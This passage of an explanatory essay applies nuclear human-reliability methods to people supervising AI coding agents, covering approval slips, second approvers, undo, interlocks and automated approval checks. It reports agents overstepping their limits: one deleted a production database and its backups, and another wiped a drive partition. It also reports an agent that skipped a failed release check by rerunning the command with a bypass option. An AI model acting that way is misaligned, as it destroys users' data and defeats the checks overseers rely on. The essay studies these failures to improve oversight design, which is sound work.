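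The method also includes the chance of running out of time. If P<sub>c</sub> is the probability of failing in one of these five ways and P<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available, the overall probability is:

P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

If a supervisor has a 0.2% chance of making an error when ordering an agent to stop and a 20% chance of being too late, the overall chance of failure is 20.16%. A less error-prone stop button would therefore hardly help unless it were also faster. The time to act can be very short. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds.

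The numbers behind IDHEAS-ECA are also partly judgement. NRC staff filled gaps in the data by interpolation and reasoning. For some factors that seemed to affect people but had no measured error rate, they raised the error probability by 10% or 20%. Porthin, Liinasuo and Kling add in *HRA of digital control rooms* that THERP's data predate such rooms, and that different methods can give significantly different results.

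### Errors on screen-based controls

A switch on an old control panel has a fixed place and a fixed function. On a screen, an operator may have to find the right page and select the right device before operating it. The NRC notes that the same action may then have different results in different modes. A developer with several agent sessions open has much the same problem.

In *SCHEME (Soft Control Human error Evaluation MEthod) for advanced MCR HRA*, Jang, Jung and Seong (2015) had 48 nuclear engineering students handle a simulated accident using screen-based controls. They counted the opportunities for each kind of error separately.

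| Error | Errors / opportunities | Estimated probability | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong screen | 4 / 2,062 | 0.20% | 0.08–0.41% |
| Chose the wrong device | 10 / 2,494 | 0.41% | 0.23–0.65% |
| Performed the wrong operation, such as "open" for "close" | 5 / 1,458 | 0.35% | 0.16–0.67% |
| Performed the right operation in the wrong mode | 8 / 648 | 1.2% | 0.67–2.1% |

The students chose the wrong device more often than they made mode errors, but they had nearly four times as many chances to choose the wrong device. Mode errors were about three times as common per opportunity.

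An earlier experiment seems to contradict this. *Basic Human Error Probabilities in Advanced MCRs when Using Soft Control* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2012) reports that 21 students acted on the wrong object 11 times (0.94%) and made only one mode error (0.085%). These rates imply about 1,176 opportunities for each kind of error, so the researchers probably counted every operation as a chance for a mode error, even on controls with only one mode.

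The choice of denominator could explain much of the disagreement. If the 2015 study had divided its eight mode errors by all 2,494 device selections, the rate would have been 0.32%, slightly below the figure for wrong devices. The rest of the difference could be chance, since the earlier experiment recorded only one error.

THERP's tables give 0.003 or 0.005 for selection errors. Jang and colleagues considered their figure of 0.0094 similar to these, given how uncertain the tables are. The group's later figure of 0.0041 falls between THERP's two values.

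Students' error rates may not be a good guide to those of professionals. Yang and Park analysed student data from a simplified simulator because professional operators rarely made errors on it. But the students in these experiments gave the plant their full attention, while a developer supervising an agent is often doing something else as well.

### One slip in a thousand approvals

If slips are independent, a supervisor with a 1% chance of a slip per prompt, the illustration used earlier, has a 63% chance of at least one slip in 100 prompts. With SPAR-H's standard value of 0.001, the supervisor reaches the same 63% chance after 1,000 prompts (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

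| Probability per action | At least one slip in 100 actions | At least one slip in 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (SPAR-H, an action) | 10% | 63% |
| 0.003 (THERP, wrong control) | 26% | 95% |
| 0.012 (Jang and colleagues, mode error) | 70% | Nearly 100% |

The last row applies only to actions that depend on the mode. All three assume that every action carries the same risk. If a person makes most of their slips on a few bad days, the average stays the same but more periods pass without a slip.

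Most slips at an approval prompt do no harm, because most requests are safe. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a single slip in 1,000 approvals has about a 1% chance of letting a dangerous one through. This estimate applies to stray keystrokes but not to habitual approval, since someone who has stopped reading will approve nearly every dangerous request. It also does not apply to slips that create the danger themselves. An order to delete a folder can do harm if it is given in the wrong session, however safe the agent's own requests are.

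### A second approver

Suppose two people review each request, and each alone would miss 1% of the dangerous ones. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 0.01%. But two people who see the same misleading summary may well miss the same thing.

THERP handles this by raising the probability that the second person fails once the first has failed. If k is the second person's usual probability of missing a dangerous request, and a is the degree of dependence between 0 and 1, the raised probability is:

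k′ = a + (1 − a)k

The handbook sets *a* at 1/20 for low dependence, 1/7 for moderate and 1/2 for high. At moderate dependence, the second person's chance of missing a dangerous request that the first has missed, k′, is 1/7 + (6/7 × 0.01), or about 15%. The first person misses 1% of dangerous requests, so both miss about 0.15% of them.

| Dependence | Chance that the second person misses what the first missed | Dangerous requests that both miss |
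|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.01% |
| Low | 6% | 0.06% |
| Moderate | 15% | 0.15% |
| High | 50.5% | 0.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 1% |

At moderate dependence, 15 times as many dangerous requests get through as would if the two approvers' errors were independent, but the second approver still catches about 85% of what the first one misses. At high dependence, the second approver catches about half of what the first one misses.

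The values of a are little more than guesses. Yang and Park report that the values never had a documented technical basis and that the handbook itself recommended revising them, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

Yang and Park are trying to replace THERP's dependence values with measurements. They looked at pairs of consecutive actions by students in a simulated reactor start-up, and estimated how much failing at the first raised the chance of failing at the second. In the eight pairs they list, the degree of dependence ranged from about 20% to 100%, always above the 14% that THERP uses for moderate dependence.

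These estimates are preliminary and probably too high. All eight pairs had at least one trial in which both actions failed, and one of the two 100% estimates is based on a single earlier failure. The estimates also describe one person performing two actions, not two people checking each other.

In another approach, developed by the NRC, analysts first decide whether two failures are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. For those in between, they analyze in detail how the first failure changes the conditions for the second.

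Designers of approvals will probably find it more useful to think about conditions than levels. A second approver who opens the request separately and records an answer before seeing the first approver's is likely to be more independent than one who sees "approved by Sam" and a button. Two people are also unlikely to press Enter by accident on the same request, so a second approver should work well against misdirected keystrokes.

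A second approver helps much less when neither person is reading the commands. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. If two such testers independently reviewed each dangerous command, both would still approve about 75% of them.

### Noticing one's own slips

People catch their own slips more often than their mistakes. The standard evidence is David Woods's 1984 study of operators in nuclear simulations and Abigail Sellen's 1994 work on how people detect everyday errors.

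A person who slips still has the right intention and can notice that the result doesn't match it. If the plan itself was wrong, the result matches the intention, so the person may need new information or a colleague to see the problem.

People catch slips by comparing what they did with what they intended, so the machine has to show what it received in a form they can check against their intention. "Approved" is poor feedback for someone who meant to send a message, because it doesn't show what they approved. "The agent is now deleting 4,200 files in customer-records" is much better. The person also needs time to act on what they see, and the GitLab engineer had hardly any.

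The Korean work on screen-based controls suggests that correcting errors can make a large difference. Jang and colleagues analysed a task in which an operator finds a valve on the screen, opens it, starts a pump and then controls the water level. Their error probabilities for the 12 steps, excluding delayed actions, add up to about a 5% chance that the operator errs somewhere. Their estimate for the whole task is only 0.5%, mainly because they expect operators to correct most errors. They took the recovery figures from a separate experiment, *An empirical study on the human error recovery failure probability* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2014).

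Supervisors of agents should not count on correcting nine errors in ten. In the valve task, an operator who opens the wrong page won't find the valve there and has to go back before continuing. But when a supervisor gives an agent a mistaken approval, the agent continues, and nothing stops the supervisor from moving on as well.

### Confirmation, delay and undo

A confirmation dialog gives people a second chance to compare what they are doing with what they intended. The NRC recommends one for extensive deletions in control-room software, and says that options which could destroy data should default to "no". It also suggests replacing a "delete" mode with a separate action for each deletion. This prevents the mode error of believing delete mode is off when it is on, which a confirmation dialog only gives people a chance to catch.

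The best evidence on confirmation comes from the hospital trial, in which one click to confirm the patient reduced wrong-patient orders by 16% and typing the patient's details reduced them by 40%. If both methods worked as well on approvals as they did on orders, and one approval in 1,000 was a slip, people would have to confirm 6,250 actions by clicking, or 2,500 by typing, to prevent one slip. Either method might be worthwhile before deleting a database but not before every file edit.

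A confirmation prompt is weakest when it only repeats the action. The officers in Hawaii and Ontario both confirmed when prompted. "Send this alert?" doesn't help someone who means to send an alert but has the wrong system open. A prompt that names the recipients, such as "Send this to everyone in Ontario?", might help them notice the mistake.

Delay and undo give people time to notice an error without asking them a question. Analysts using SPAR-H, a method applied to nuclear plants, multiply the error probability by 0.1 if the operator has extra time and by 0.01 if the time is "expansive". These factors can't be assumed to hold for an email or a code change. The NRC declined to include similar numbers in IDHEAS-ECA because its staff had not studied recovery thoroughly enough.

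The hospital records show that people can catch many slips if they have time. Clinicians withdrew thousands of wrong-patient orders within minutes. They could do this only because the orders were still reversible.

Letting people undo actions usually takes less time than delaying every action, because undoing takes time only when something has gone wrong. Claude Code's auto mode relies on undo for edits inside a project. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, these edits skip the automated check because developers can review them through version control, which keeps earlier copies of the files.

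But undo has to cover everything the agent can do. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from Google's Antigravity that was supposed to clear one project's cache but deleted a whole drive partition. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. For actions like this, the only realistic way to recover is a delay or a backup that the agent can't reach.

### Blocking an action until a condition is met

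Engineers can also make the wrong action impossible. They can design a valve to stay shut while the tank is full, or software to cancel an approval when the files it refers to have changed. Unlike a confirmation, such a block doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

How well a lock works depends on the condition its designer chooses. A lock that allows deletions only in test projects won't help a developer who deletes the wrong test project. If a lock often stops legitimate work, people will look for ways around it.

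Agents also bypass checks. In one incident that Anthropic recorded internally, an agent's command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skipped the check. A block meant to catch the supervisor's slips should therefore be one that neither the supervisor nor the agent can casually turn off.

### Pointing, speaking and training

Japanese railway workers point at a signal or gauge and say its state aloud before acting. This practice, called pointing and calling, makes the worker look at the object and gives the worker and any colleague nearby a chance to hear that something is wrong. The evidence usually cited for it comes from simple laboratory tasks, so it is hard to tell how well the method would work for someone supervising software.

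A developer could say "billing, live database, delete" before approving an action. The closest measured comparison is probably with the clinicians who had to type the patient's details, because they also had to produce the information themselves instead of agreeing to it. But people can learn to recite words without looking, just as they learn to click, so the habit is best kept for a few dangerous actions.

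Training helps more with mistakes than with slips. It can teach a pilot that the thrust levers will move forward again, but a developer who pressed Enter while writing a message already knew what Enter does. Professional operators rarely made errors on the simplified simulator, which suggests that expertise helped, but it's unclear whether they made fewer slips or only understood the plant better.

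Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend training supervisors to recognise fatigue and rotating them so that their attention can recover. They also want designers to add "strategic points of friction". They base these recommendations on earlier research on automation and don't test them on supervisors of agents. Rotation seems sensible for a control room with several operators, but a developer working alone has nobody to hand over to.

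Practice could be more useful if it included errors. A supervisor who has stopped the wrong agent in an exercise knows what that error looks like and how to recover from it. Ontario's alert officers might have sent their correction sooner if they had rehearsed sending one.

### Handing routine approvals to an automated check

If people slip because they answer too many prompts, software could answer most of them, as the classifier does in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier's quick first stage blocks anything suspicious, and its slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one blocked.

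Anthropic tested the two-stage system on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But the full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user wrote "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, but a large improvement for someone who has switched approval prompts off.

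The classifier removes many chances to approve something by accident. It also catches some of the agent's own errors. In one such case, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which is the same kind of error as choosing the wrong patient from a list.

The classifier is less suited to catching a supervisor's own slips, because it checks actions against what the user has asked for. If a developer types "delete the old export folder" in the wrong session, the classifier has no evidence that the developer meant another session, so it treats the order as a clear instruction. It may still block the deletion as destructive.

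#### Do slips move to the rules?

The main objection to automated approval is that people still have to write the rules. They decide which commands to allow and which servers to trust, and they can mistype a folder name or save a rule in the wrong project. A slip in a rule can let through every action that matches the rule, not just one action as a slip at a prompt would.

If 1,000 similar actions need approval and a person has a 0.1% chance of a slip each time, answering every prompt leads to one wrong approval on average. Writing a single rule covering all of them, with the same 0.1% chance of a slip, also leads to one wrong approval on average, but with a 99.9% chance of none and a 0.1% chance of 1,000. A rule is harder to get right than a keypress, so the real chance of a slip is probably higher, which would make the average worse than with prompts.

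People can check a rule much more thoroughly than they can check 1,000 prompts. They can write it when nothing is interrupting them and ask a colleague to read it. Software can test it against last month's commands and list those the rule would have allowed. If these checks catch 95% of faulty rules, even a 1% chance of a slip in writing a rule leaves only a 0.05% chance that a faulty one goes into use, half the 0.1% rate assumed for prompts.

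This reply is convincing only if people make the checks. Many Claude Code users wrote very broad rules for convenience, and Anthropic admits that its list of broad rules for auto mode to ignore is incomplete. A rule also stays in force after everyone has forgotten it, so an expiry date would help, as it would with a suspended setting.

### Why there is no rate for supervisors of agents

To calculate an error probability, researchers need to count both the slips and the opportunities. Public incident records provide neither.

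Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents from two databases containing 3,754 records. In 261 of the incidents, the agent went beyond what the user had delegated. In 81, users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain it, and in 38 they could not tell what it was doing. An incident could count under more than one category.

None of these categories is a slip by the supervisor. Wang and colleagues based them on what observers could see and deliberately avoided inferring intentions or mental states. This made the coding more reliable, but it also meant they could not identify slips, because a slip is by definition a difference between an action and an intention.

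The records would not have supported such a category anyway. Wang and colleagues wanted to compare incidents by features such as approval requirements and background execution, but reports seldom described these consistently, so the comparison used two broad levels of autonomy instead. The user took part in each of the agent's contributions in the 453 lower-level incidents, while the agent took the lead in the 242 higher-level ones.

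The count of 695 is incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the records that their search had passed over and found 23 more relevant incidents, which suggests that they missed roughly 230 in all. The databases also contain only failures that someone reported publicly, so they will almost never include a case where a developer approves the wrong command and restores the affected file a minute later.

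Even a complete list of slips wouldn't show how often they occur without the total number of approvals, mode changes and instructions. Companies that make agents have those totals, but their logs record only what users pressed, which may differ from what they intended.

### What a log would need to record

A useful log would record different things for each kind of slip.

| Kind of slip | Evidence to record | Opportunities to count |
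|---|---|---|
| Mode error | The mode before and after each input, what last changed it, and any quick reversal | Inputs whose effect depends on the mode |
| Wrong-target error | Which sessions were open, which one received the instruction, and whether the user soon sent a similar one elsewhere | Instructions sent while several sessions were open |
| Outdated-state error | What the screen showed, when the user last looked, and what had changed since | Actions taken after a relevant change |
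| Reflexive or misdirected approval | The time since the prompt appeared, recent keypresses, and unsent text in the message box | Prompts that the user answered |

These signs only identify likely slips, so someone would have to ask a sample of users what they meant to do, as the hospital researchers did. The share of flagged cases that are real errors could be much lower than in the hospitals, because developers often change their minds.

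Nuclear researchers already collect data in a similar way. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) describes a Korean project that gathered 165 records of licensed crews' regular training in digital control rooms from 2017 to 2019. Analysts use video, audio, the history of alarms and plant measurements, and a list of the equipment operators used by hand. Other experts then check the results. Because the crews follow written procedures, the analysts can compare each action with what the operator was supposed to do. Developers seldom have such a procedure, so their intentions are harder to establish.

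Estimating the slip rate takes a lot of data for one team to collect. If the true rate is 0.001 per approval, 3,000 approvals still have about a 5% chance of containing no slips. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, a study would need around 100 slips, or about 100,000 approvals. The vendor of a popular coding agent could presumably collect that many very quickly.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle, because a record of every keypress would also show how hard someone works and what they decided not to send. A vendor could avoid much of this problem by storing only the intervals between keys and whether the message box was empty, and by asking users to volunteer.

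### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers

European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include some systems used in hiring and policing but not ordinary coding agents. According to a summary by Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, interpret its outputs, intervene in its operation, and override or reverse what it does. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

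Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not slips. The difference matters because a supervisor can distrust an agent completely and still stop the wrong one. Warnings about automation bias might make people read prompts more carefully, but they would not have helped the Cursor user whose keypress approved a pop-up.

Some of the duties would still help with slips. A person who can reverse an output can undo an accidental approval. Article 14 also calls for suitable interface tools, which a regulator could reasonably read as covering confusing modes and badly placed prompts. For remote biometric identification, the article generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The separation matters because the benefit of a second person depends heavily on their independence from the first.
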